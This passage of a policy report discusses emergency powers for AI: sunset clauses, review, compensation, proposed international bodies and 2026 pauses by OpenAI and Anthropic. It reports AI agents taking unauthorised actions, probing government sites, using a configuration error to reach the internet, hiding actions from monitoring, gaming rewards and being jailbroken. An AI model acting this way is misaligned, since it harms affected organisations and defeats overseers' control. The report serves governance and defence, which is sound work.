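Three cases chosen to illustrate a theory cannot show how often the ratchet works, and Kreuder-Sonnen does not claim they do. The Greek case looks weaker now than it did in 2019, because the special surveillance of Greece that followed the loans ended in 2022. It is also hard to call the WHO case an abuse, because the members voted for the new power after seeing the warnings work.

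Emergency powers can also shrink. E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, Kreuder-Sonnen's summary of a later book, describes how the Security Council put terrorism suspects on a blacklist with no means of appeal. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down European measures implementing the sanctions, and the Security Council gradually made concessions. The WHO also lost some authority after the backlash over the 2009 pandemic. Kreuder-Sonnen concludes that emergency powers survive if their supporters can persuade others that the threat is still serious, that the measures work and that the drawbacks are tolerable. The blacklist stripped individuals of basic rights as fear of terrorism was fading.

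On this theory, emergency powers over AI would probably last. Models keep improving, so the fear may not fade. A suspension also falls mainly on companies, which attract less sympathy than a person whose bank account has been frozen. However, frontier developers can afford far more lawyers and lobbyists than blacklisted suspects could.

The danger does not rule out giving an AI body any powers. Kreuder-Sonnen points out that international organisations lack "emergency constitutions", so in a crisis they tend to act informally, in secret and outside the law. A body with no emergency powers might improvise some, as the WHO did in 2003. If its powers were narrow and written down, everyone would at least know their limits.

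### Building in an end

The simplest safeguard is a sunset clause, but the WHO has renewed its polio emergency for more than 12 years. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger version in 2004, in which the vote needed for each extension rises from a simple majority to 60%, 70% and finally 80%. In a council of 20 states, the first vote would need 11 in favour and the fourth would need 16, so any five states could then end the measure. The time limit should apply to the measure itself, because a limit tied to a declared emergency would miss measures taken without one. A committee of the International Law Association found that states have often taken emergency measures without a formal declaration.

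Review by an independent person can also reverse the effect of a veto. The Security Council created an ombudsperson for its Al-Qaida blacklist in 2009. Under a 2011 rule, when the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the name comes off the list after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep it or one member takes the case to the full Council. A suspended developer could have a similar right to review, with a deadline measured in days, and the suspension would lapse unless governments agreed to continue it.

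Compensation makes a false alarm less unfair and encourages reporting. Britain paid farmers more than £1 billion for animals slaughtered during the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, and a farmer who expects payment has less reason to hide sick animals. Compensating AI developers would cost far more. If a body wrongly suspended ten models a year, and each suspension lost the developer $2 billion, full compensation would come to $20 billion a year. A fund could cover part of the loss and pay nothing to developers whose carelessness caused the alarm.

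Limits fixed in advance need more care, because Heath's main example of failure is a plan that was too rigid. The WHO had prepared for a deadly bird flu, with six phases and set policies for each. When a milder virus arrived in 2009, the WHO kept moving up the phases and quietly removed references to severity from its documents. Advance rules should probably restrict what officials may do without prescribing their response. A rule that no suspension may exceed two weeks without a vote, or that the body may never take a copy of a model's weights, does not depend on predicting the next emergency.

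### When is it safe to lift a limit?

An end date protects against abuse but not against ending a measure too early. Finke's paper, presented at a machine-learning workshop in July 2026, examines this problem for a much larger measure, a cap on the computing power used to train an AI model. The paper assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed up to it. Finke looked at existing treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

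Finke then grades seven approaches to relaxing the cap. The most important criterion is how accurately a condition tracks the real danger, followed by how much freedom it leaves states, how easily they can verify it, and whether it has worked before.

| Approach | Accuracy | Freedom of states | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
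| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that states set later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The grades are Finke's own judgements, and some look generous. A quiet year under a cap is weak evidence of what would happen without one, as Finke accepts, and somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose.

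Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If governments had not accepted the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre.

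The plan has a weakness at the five-year mark. If governments can agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, the cap presumably lapses, so the government most eager to build can get its way by rejecting every proposal. Developers who expected this would prepare for it. If they kept buying chips, and would otherwise have quadrupled their computing power each year, the largest training run could grow by a factor of up to 4⁵, or about 1,000, when the cap ended. That jump could cause the kind of capability shock the agreement was meant to prevent. Finke recognises that developers may stockpile and recommends raising the cap gradually, but gradual increases depend on agreed conditions. Nobody has written those conditions yet, so Finke could not grade this approach for accuracy or verifiability.

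Parts of the plan suit a short emergency measure better than a five-year cap. With a four-month notice period, no country could escape a two-week suspension by leaving the agreement. In the first few days of a suspension, when people know what has gone wrong, an organisation that already exists could set the conditions for lifting it.

Those conditions would have to be demanding. A rule that only required a developer to repair every known flaw would have let OpenAI restart its cyber tests in July, and its agents were back on the internet within a day. Finke describes a similar problem in tests of an AI system's defences. No tester got harmful output in all ten test cases during 3,000 hours of paid attempts, but several people did within five days of the start of an open challenge. A safer rule would let a suspended system restart in stages while outsiders tried to break the repair, and would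 stop it again if they succeeded.

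## What could be done in the first days

In the first days of an AI emergency, the useful measures would come from people who already control the developer's servers, a cloud company's computers, the software under attack or a government's legal powers. The times below are rough estimates, counted from when someone with authority decides to act.

| Who | Measure | Speed | Main cost | Reversible? |
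|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stop a test or training run | Minutes to hours | Delay; safety tests may stop too | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Developer | Withdraw a model or some features | Hours | Users lose a tool they rely on | Yes |
| Cloud or data-centre operator | Suspend a customer's computers | Minutes to hours | Harmless services may stop too | Mostly, if the operator keeps the data |
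| Defenders | Repair vulnerable systems | Days to months | Testing and downtime | Usually |
| Defenders | Use a capable model before the public can | Days | More people could leak or misuse it | Access can end, but users keep what they learned |
| Government | Warn the public or other states | Hours | Attackers can read the warning | No |
| Government | Restrict a model | Hours to weeks | Lost business and trust | Yes, in law |
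| Government | Send experts or equipment | Days to months | Fewer staff at home | Yes |

### Pauses that developers chose

Companies and the US government took several of these measures in 2026.

| Measure | Decided by | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks | Anthropic | April | After about a month |
| Foreign nationals, and in practice everyone, lose access to two Anthropic models | US government | 12 June | 1 July for most users |
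| OpenAI stops tool-using models in its research clusters | OpenAI | July | In stages; much work still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training | OpenAI | After the July attack on Hugging Face | After two weeks |
| OpenAI holds back its largest training run | OpenAI | By 18 August | 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses outside cyber tests and riskier training | Anthropic | Summer, after its own breaches | Mostly within weeks; some training still paused on 31 August |
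| OpenAI limits access to Astra's advanced cyber skills | OpenAI | Announced 1 September | No end date given |
| OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | OpenAI | 25 September | 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Reported 28 September | No new date given at the time |

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then restarted the work piece by piece. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. The pause applied only to the latest models OpenAI meant to release, and smaller training runs continued while the largest was on hold.

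OpenAI's second reason to slow down was that it could not rule out Critical cyber skills in Astra. It reached this conclusion on the night of 6 August and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), the company's own rules committed it to pausing development at that level. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration".

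Anthropic acted in much the same way. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training in September, hours after disclosing that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Reuters later reported a different cause, a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits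 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood had verified this.

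It is hard to tell what the summer's pauses achieved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests modelled on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and it had changed how it trained the model as well as taking more time. Less than a month after restarting its largest training run, it had to pause again. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its scope, so a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

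OpenAI admits to "great cost and delays" but gives no figure. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. A developer that pauses also worries about rivals that keep working. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in two weeks. That lead is modest if rivals gain it once but large if they gain it every month.

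Pausing everything can also stop the work that shows how dangerous a model is. While Anthropic's outside cyber tests were on hold, independent testers had less chance to find out what its unreleased models could do. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving safety research into its more secure environments first. An emergency order should probably make a similar exception for supervised safety tests.

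A training pause is easy to reverse because developers save copies of a model as they train it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company saw signs in February that Mythos Preview was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. Developers lose more work if they notice a problem later.

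OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The pause would then come within about an hour, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. Anthropic has a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run. Both systems still depend on people taking alarms seriously, and Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives.

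### The American order of June

The only measure a government imposed was also the most disruptive for the public. At 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

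Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

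Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested could write the same code. The models tested included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. If Anthropic is right, the order could not have kept this ability from anyone. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but other laboratories could repeat the comparison.

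The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Users got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after losing it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome "a fragile truce". Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often. CyberScoop expects this to make defensive security work harder, and quotes Christopher Padilla, a former export-control official, on "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

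The order shows that a government can act quickly when it already has the legal power, but that the result can be clumsy when officials do not know what a developer is able to switch off. Officials wanted to exclude foreigners, but the developer could only cut off access for everyone. Developers could tell governments in advance whether they can restrict a model by country, customer or function. The order's wording also covered potential helpers, including the British staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

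Broader government powers are now under debate in Washington, where lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website.

### Cutting off the computers

If a developer cannot stop a model, or a thief is running a stolen copy, the company that owns the computers may be able to shut it down. A cloud operator can suspend a customer's account in minutes. But it usually sees how much computing a customer uses and little of what the programs do, so someone else may have to identify the dangerous account. The operator also has to avoid cutting off a hospital that shares the account or depends on a service running there. Saving the contents of the machines before shutting them down preserves evidence and makes the shutdown easier to reverse.

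Suspending one account may only move the problem to another provider. In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before ending its hosting. Parler was back online with another company about five weeks later, even though it was a well-known business that had to negotiate in public. Someone with stolen payment cards, or an agent that could open accounts itself, would need far less time. Operators would therefore have to share information about the threat and act at about the same time.

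### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A developer can shut down a closed model, whose weights it has kept to itself. But anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can copy it for others or retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone use it.

In 2023, Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but copies continued to circulate. Hosting sites can refuse to distribute a leaked model and cloud companies can refuse to run it, which may reduce its use, but neither measure stops people from running copies on their own computers.

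Containing a closed model can therefore give defenders time only until an open model catches up. Epoch AI put this delay at about a year in 2024 and about three months in late 2025, and about four months is a reasonable working figure for 2026. At four months, an open model comparable to Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, would appear around 3 January 2027. Defenders who had started work on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical skills, would have 149 days before that date.

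That is less generous than it sounds. If manufacturers took the 90 days that security researchers customarily allow them to repair a flaw, everyone else would have

149 − 90 = 59 days

to install the repair. By coincidence, Microsoft's repair for the flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware had been available for exactly 59 days when the attack began in May 2017, and more than 200,000 computers still lacked it. The calculation also assumes that defenders find every important flaw on the first day.

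The delay could be shorter than four months. That estimate is an average over general tests, and a specific skill may spread sooner, as Anthropic's comparison with Kimi K2.7 suggests. If the model were stolen, there would be no delay. Keeping a dangerous model off the market might give defenders more time, because developers of open models could otherwise train them on its answers.

### Repairing systems and lending out the model

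Engineers may be able to block an attack within hours by disconnecting a machine or closing off the route attackers use. A lasting repair takes longer, because someone has to write, test and distribute it, then persuade users to install it. The work can stall at any of these points. While testing its defences for the October restart, OpenAI found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version, so everyone using the released version remained exposed for months.

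A model that is good at finding software flaws can also help people repair them. In April, according to Gizmodo, Anthropic announced that it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's cyber skills. It gave access to a small number of organisations doing defensive work through Project Glasswing. OpenAI planned something similar for Astra, starting with a small group of testers and then widening access for defenders. During testing, Astra had already found two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and OpenAI was reporting them to the maintainers.

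This is only a partial barrier. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, so about one in 12 got past the model's own refusals, though further filters might have caught some. Early access also lets a company decide whose hospitals and banks are better protected. According to Fortune, OpenAI regards cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue, so it may favour customers who can pay over those most at risk.

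### A web address and half a trillion dollars

WannaCry shows how much one person can do with the right knowledge and an ordinary tool. The program locked the files on a computer, demanded a ransom and spread to other machines by itself. Before doing any damage, it tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody owned, and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, noticed the address while studying the program and registered it for about $11, hoping to track the infections. This stopped the attack about seven hours after it began, though he realized that only afterwards.

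Luck played a large part in this. If the program had not included the check, no web address would have stopped it. New versions also appeared within days. Hutchins's action did not help computers that were already locked, but he needed no permission from a government or an international organisation. Microsoft moved quickly too, because it already had the engineers and a way to distribute software. By the next day it had released free fixes even for versions of Windows it no longer supported.

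Central banks acted on a far larger scale in 2008. Banks outside the United States had borrowed heavily in dollars, which their own central banks could not print. The Federal Reserve supplied dollars through swap lines. It gave a foreign central bank dollars in return for that bank's currency, and the two agreed to reverse the exchange later at the same rate. If a euro was worth $1.40, for example, the European Central Bank could exchange €10 billion for $14 billion, lend the dollars to European banks, and later return them to the Federal Reserve with interest. If a European bank failed to repay, the European Central Bank bore the loss.

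Three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, the Federal Reserve added $180 billion to its swap lines and opened new ones with Japan, Britain and Canada. It could do so because it had used such arrangements since 1962 and had reopened them with the European and Swiss central banks in December 2007. By mid-October it had removed the limits for four partners. The amount outstanding peaked at more than $580 billion in December 2008, and every borrower repaid in full.

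Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from such cases that crisis responses work best when they use institutions, expertise and monitoring that already exist. The Federal Reserve already had the dollars and Hutchins already had a copy of the program, so neither had to wait for new powers or a new team. In an AI emergency, the people able to act this quickly would mostly work at AI developers, cloud companies and software firms.

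In the 2008 financial crisis, countries that needed dollars depended on the Federal Reserve, which chose whom to help. It gave dollar swap lines to 14 central banks and turned down Iceland, whose banks collapsed that October. A country without a frontier AI developer could be in Iceland's position when companies decide who gets early access to a model that finds software flaws.

### What an international body would add

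An international body would be too slow for the first hour and would own none of the switches. It could do more over the following days, starting with a shared diagnosis. In June, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
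- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find it.

Anthropic is drafting this scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so the companies that sell the models would also decide how to grade their failures. An international body could have asked AI security institutes in several countries to score the Amazon report independently. Within days, the institutes could have found out whether other models could do the same, which was the main fact in dispute.

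The body could also arrange help. After ransomware attacks on Costa Rica's government in April 2022, the United States did not announce $25 million for the country's cyber defences until March 2023. A list of available experts, with legal terms agreed in advance as in the nuclear Assistance Convention, would shorten such delays. For AI, the list could include early access to models, with places reserved for countries that have no domestic developer to ask.

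The body's third task would be to keep national measures compatible. If one government orders cloud companies to cut off a stolen model while another is secretly watching it to trace the thief, each can ruin the other's work. Governments would need no new legal powers to agree on a list of affected systems and a time to act. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing technical measures in advance, including shutdown protocols and ways to distribute repairs, and setting up networks through which experts in different countries can contact one another directly.

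People outside government need reliable information as well. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each knows about its own case, but only OpenAI can see the whole pattern. A single public account, without details that would help attackers, could show a hospital in a country nobody has contacted what to look for in its logs.

### Plans and rehearsals

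All of this depends on national officials knowing what to do, and the evidence suggests that many are poorly prepared. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assess 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The same is true of the capacity to control how people deploy AI systems. The report also finds clear gaps in emergency response, learning from past incidents and cross-border exercises. Some governments may be better prepared than they appear, because the assessment would miss secret plans, but such plans are of little use to a foreign agency that has to work with them.

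Some governments have started to practise responding to AI incidents. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held what it described as the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. More than 50 people from agencies and companies talked through an invented incident for four hours. In January 2025 CISA published a guide to voluntary information sharing. Such an exercise can show who thinks they are in charge, but it doesn't test whether a shutdown would work.

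Britain's experience with WannaCry is a good argument for going further. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, found that the health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it with local health organisations. When the attack came, hospitals were unsure whom to report it to. Many could not use email, because the attack had reached their systems or staff had switched the systems off as a precaution, so staff used their own phones and WhatsApp.

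A useful AI exercise could be equally mundane. A government could ask a developer on a Friday evening to cut off one group of test users, then measure how long the developer took and how many other people lost access.

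## Proposed bodies and the alternatives to them

Most proposed international AI bodies would regulate AI development in ordinary times. Some would also handle emergencies, but few of the designs explain who would declare one or how quickly the body could act. The main alternatives are to rely on existing law, draft agreements now and wait for a crisis, or give the AI security institutes more work.

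### Six designs

The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). National regulators would use it to prevent AI crises or stop them spreading. Bremmer and Suleyman compare the largest technology companies to banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system, so they want the board to work with the companies directly. The essay does not specify what would trigger action by the board, how it would vote or what orders it could issue.

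The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would have far more power. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), written for Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, describes MAGIC as the only institution in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep each training run below 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch". Regulators would watch for danger, raise an alarm if the risk passed an agreed threshold, and then halt a training run or withdraw a model. They would hold regular drills to measure how long this took. A government that dislikes a global monopoly could still run such drills with its own developers without a treaty.

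*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let companies and states keep building advanced AI if it passes inspection. AI security institutes would set a threshold for computing power and test any model above it at intervals during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure the developer paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China as members.

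The treaty depends heavily on tests that the institutes do not fully trust. Britain's institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. An institute may also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on its own country's models, in which case Chinese officials would have to accept American results and vice versa. The recommended provisions contain no rule for settling disagreements between them.

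*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would track AI chips, and members could respond to violations with sanctions or, as a last resort, by disrupting another country's project.

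The agreement would also ban some research, because better methods would gradually make the cap useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the cap after

ln(100)/ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

They concede that their plan would give up America's lead and might leak secrets to inspectors, and that no government is ready to adopt it.

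A Chinese-led proposal comes closer to an emergency service. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for governments to be able to act together to suspend hazardous research, halt dangerous deployments and restrict flows of money and technology. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. A United Nations platform, mandated by the General Assembly, would coordinate AI safety more broadly. The report cites the WHO's Emergency Committee as the model for joint intervention, an odd choice because that committee only gives advice and the WHO has no power to freeze funds.

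*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggests a general treaty to which governments would add separate protocols. The protocol on safety would leave low-risk AI alone and require licences for riskier systems. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk until adequate safeguards existed. A core group of countries could start without the rest.

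| Design | Trigger | Decision-maker | Powers | Members | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geotechnology Stability Board | An AI crisis, not defined further | National regulators | Coordinate prevention and response | States, with companies involved | Partners, as large banks are in finance |
| MAGIC | Risk above an agreed threshold | National and international regulators | Halt training; withdraw models | States that sign | Barred from the most advanced AI |
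| Conditional treaty | A model above a computing threshold fails its tests | AI security institutes | Require states to pause development | States, including the US and China | Must submit to audits |
| Superintelligence agreement | Training above a fixed cap, or banned research | US–China council, which could expand | Ban, inspect, sanction, disrupt | As many states as possible | Must obey limits and accept monitoring of chips |
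| World Internet Conference plan | A potential catastrophic or strategic risk | Governments acting together | Suspend research, deployment and funding | UN members | Must assess risks and share information |
| CIGI framework convention | A system's risk tier | A council of states, with scientific advice | License, restrict or prohibit | A core group at first, then all states | Need licences for riskier systems |

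Only the Geotechnology Stability Board and the joint intervention in the World Internet Conference's plan are mainly for responding to emergencies. MAGIC and the conditional treaty are standing limits on development that include a power to stop a dangerous project. The superintelligence agreement and the framework convention are also standing limits on development.

The two emergency designs are also the vaguest about when the body would act. Standing limits can be more precise because a regulator can measure computing power before anything goes wrong. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would almost certainly have prevented the incidents of 2026, but only because the models involved could not have been built. A government that wants both those models and protection from accidents gets little practical guidance from either kind of design.

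### What a "stability board" could borrow from finance

The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009, after the financial crisis showed how poorly regulators in different countries coordinated. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from 24 countries and the European Union, along with bodies such as the IMF. The FSB looks for weaknesses in the financial system, coordinates new standards and reviews whether its members have adopted them. It decides by consensus, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. It has no money to lend to a failing bank and cannot order a bank to do anything.

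The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has no enforcement powers of its own, so its influence comes mostly from its members, who have them at home. Each year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, currently about 30. A bank that scores above a set threshold must hold extra capital and faces closer supervision, but national regulators enforce both.

Credit Suisse, one of the banks on that list, showed how little the FSB can do when a government prefers to improvise. Switzerland had a plan to wind the bank up under international standards, and had worked on it with American and British regulators for years. When the bank was about to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss government instead used emergency powers to arrange a takeover by its rival UBS over a weekend. The FSB could only study the decision afterwards. The preparation may still have helped, since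 the regulators already knew one another and the bank.

A board for AI would start with a weaker version of this arrangement, because almost every country has a central bank but few have a regulator that can order a frontier developer to stop. The board would have little to coordinate if its members could not give such orders at home.

The FSB's crisis management groups may be the part most worth copying. Each large international bank has a group of regulators, from its home country and the other countries where it matters most, who plan for its failure. An AI version could have one group for each frontier developer. If OpenAI had had such a group, it might have included Australia, and Australian officials would then have known whom to call.

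The FSB also has a fairness problem. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that developing countries had little say in the financial rules written after 2008, although the crisis had hurt them too. The FSB consults about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups but gives them no vote on its decisions.

### Is existing law enough?

The legal scholar Jon Truby argued in December 2025 that the world could manage an AI emergency under existing law if governments planned ahead. Existing law supports this more than talk of a legal vacuum suggests. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for deaths on British warships that had struck mines in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The court also recognised that states have a general duty not to knowingly let others use their territory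 to harm another state. A government that knew an AI model in its territory was attacking a foreign power grid could hardly claim that it had no duty to act.

Existing treaties also provide some of the machinery. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which China has not joined, each member must have a contact point that other members can reach at any hour for help with an investigation. The United States and Australia both belong, so they had a working channel throughout the 83 days between the break-in at the Medicare portal and OpenAI's email. It did not help because neither government knew there was anything to ask about.

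Existing institutions could also divide AI emergencies by the kind of harm. If someone used AI to make a pathogen, the WHO's rules would apply as they would to any other outbreak. The FSB and central banks could deal with a market crash caused by AI, and Wilkinson and colleagues suggest extending the FSB's crisis arrangements to cover such crashes. They also suggest that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies prepare procedures for cross-border AI incidents, which it could start using without a new treaty.

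This division works less well when the danger is the model itself. A stolen model might threaten banks, laboratories and power grids at once, and a capability shock may have harmed nobody yet, so no existing institution would clearly be responsible. The Corfu Channel rule doesn't fill this gap, because it depends on what a government knows, and a government may know nothing about a model until the developer reports it. Truby's condition that governments plan ahead is therefore demanding. They would need to agree on who leads when the kind of harm is unclear, and to require companies to report models much earlier.

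### Waiting for the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree to binding limits on frontier AI before a crisis forces them to. They think four factors determine whether a crisis then leads to effective rules: people see it as a shared threat, someone has the authority to act, channels for cooperation already exist, and the main players' interests align. The table applies these factors to the three crises they studied, mostly following their account.

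| Factor | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | WannaCry, 2017 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threat | Yes; banks were failing across major economies | Yes; the attack was global and untargeted | Disputed; governments argued over blame |
| Legitimate authority | Central banks and finance ministries | Britain's new cyber centre; nobody worldwide | The WHO, but without enforcement powers |
| Existing channels | Strong | Informal and mostly national | The WHO's emergency procedure, which worked badly |
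| Aligned interests | Broadly | Within Britain | No; countries competed for vaccines |
| Result | The FSB and stricter rules for banks | Reforms in Britain, few elsewhere | Little lasting change, in their view |

The pattern looks convincing partly because Wilkinson and colleagues knew the results when they judged the factors. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, so three crises are too few to show which factor matters most. Their judgement of COVID-19 is also debatable, because the pandemic did lead to the WHO's higher level of alarm and to the still unfinished Pandemic Agreement.

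Chernobyl fits their theory less well than they suggest. They expect a crisis to produce lasting rules most readily when it harms all the major powers equally, so that none can shift the blame. The accident was plainly a Soviet failure and its fallout landed mainly on Europe, yet the two nuclear treaties followed within months. So uneven harm does not always prevent agreement, at least on rules as weak as those.

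If Wilkinson and colleagues are right about equal harm, many plausible AI crises would be bad times to negotiate a treaty. For example, a larger version of the 2026 incidents, with an American developer at fault, would give China someone to blame and the United States a reason to play down the accident.

Their advice to draft agreements in advance does not depend on the theory being right. The drafts would settle the scope, the main duties and the wording. Each should have separate parts, so that governments can use the ones that suit the event and amend them later. Governments should also plan to use existing enforcement bodies, at least alongside any new ones. The drafts could include "red lines", agreed descriptions of unacceptable risks that would trigger a procedure.

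Drafting a text in advance takes few resources, but the text is less useful without a treaty to attach it to, and AI has no treaty like the Montreal Protocol. The Kigali Amendment, the main example cited of a draft made in advance, changed that protocol, which already had members, meetings and a fund for poorer countries.

### What happened to the UN's Emergency Platform

States have already considered a modest emergency power for the United Nations. In March 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked them for standing authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" after a major global shock. The platform would have temporarily brought together governments, UN agencies, companies and others. It would have had no permanent staff and no power to give orders. Guterres's examples of shocks included pandemics and large-scale disruption in cyberspace, so an AI emergency could easily have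 qualified.

UN members did not create the platform the Secretary-General wanted when they adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024. They asked him instead to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response to global shocks, within his existing authority and in consultation with member states. Some governments had worried that the platform would duplicate existing bodies, or expand the Secretary-General's role and reduce theirs.

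States will accept being convened in some cases. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Guterres set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance without needing a new mandate. The authority that states refused was a standing one, for emergencies they could not yet foresee. An AI body that could order a suspension would need much more authority than that, which suggests that states would resist the stronger designs.

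### Where governments and companies stand

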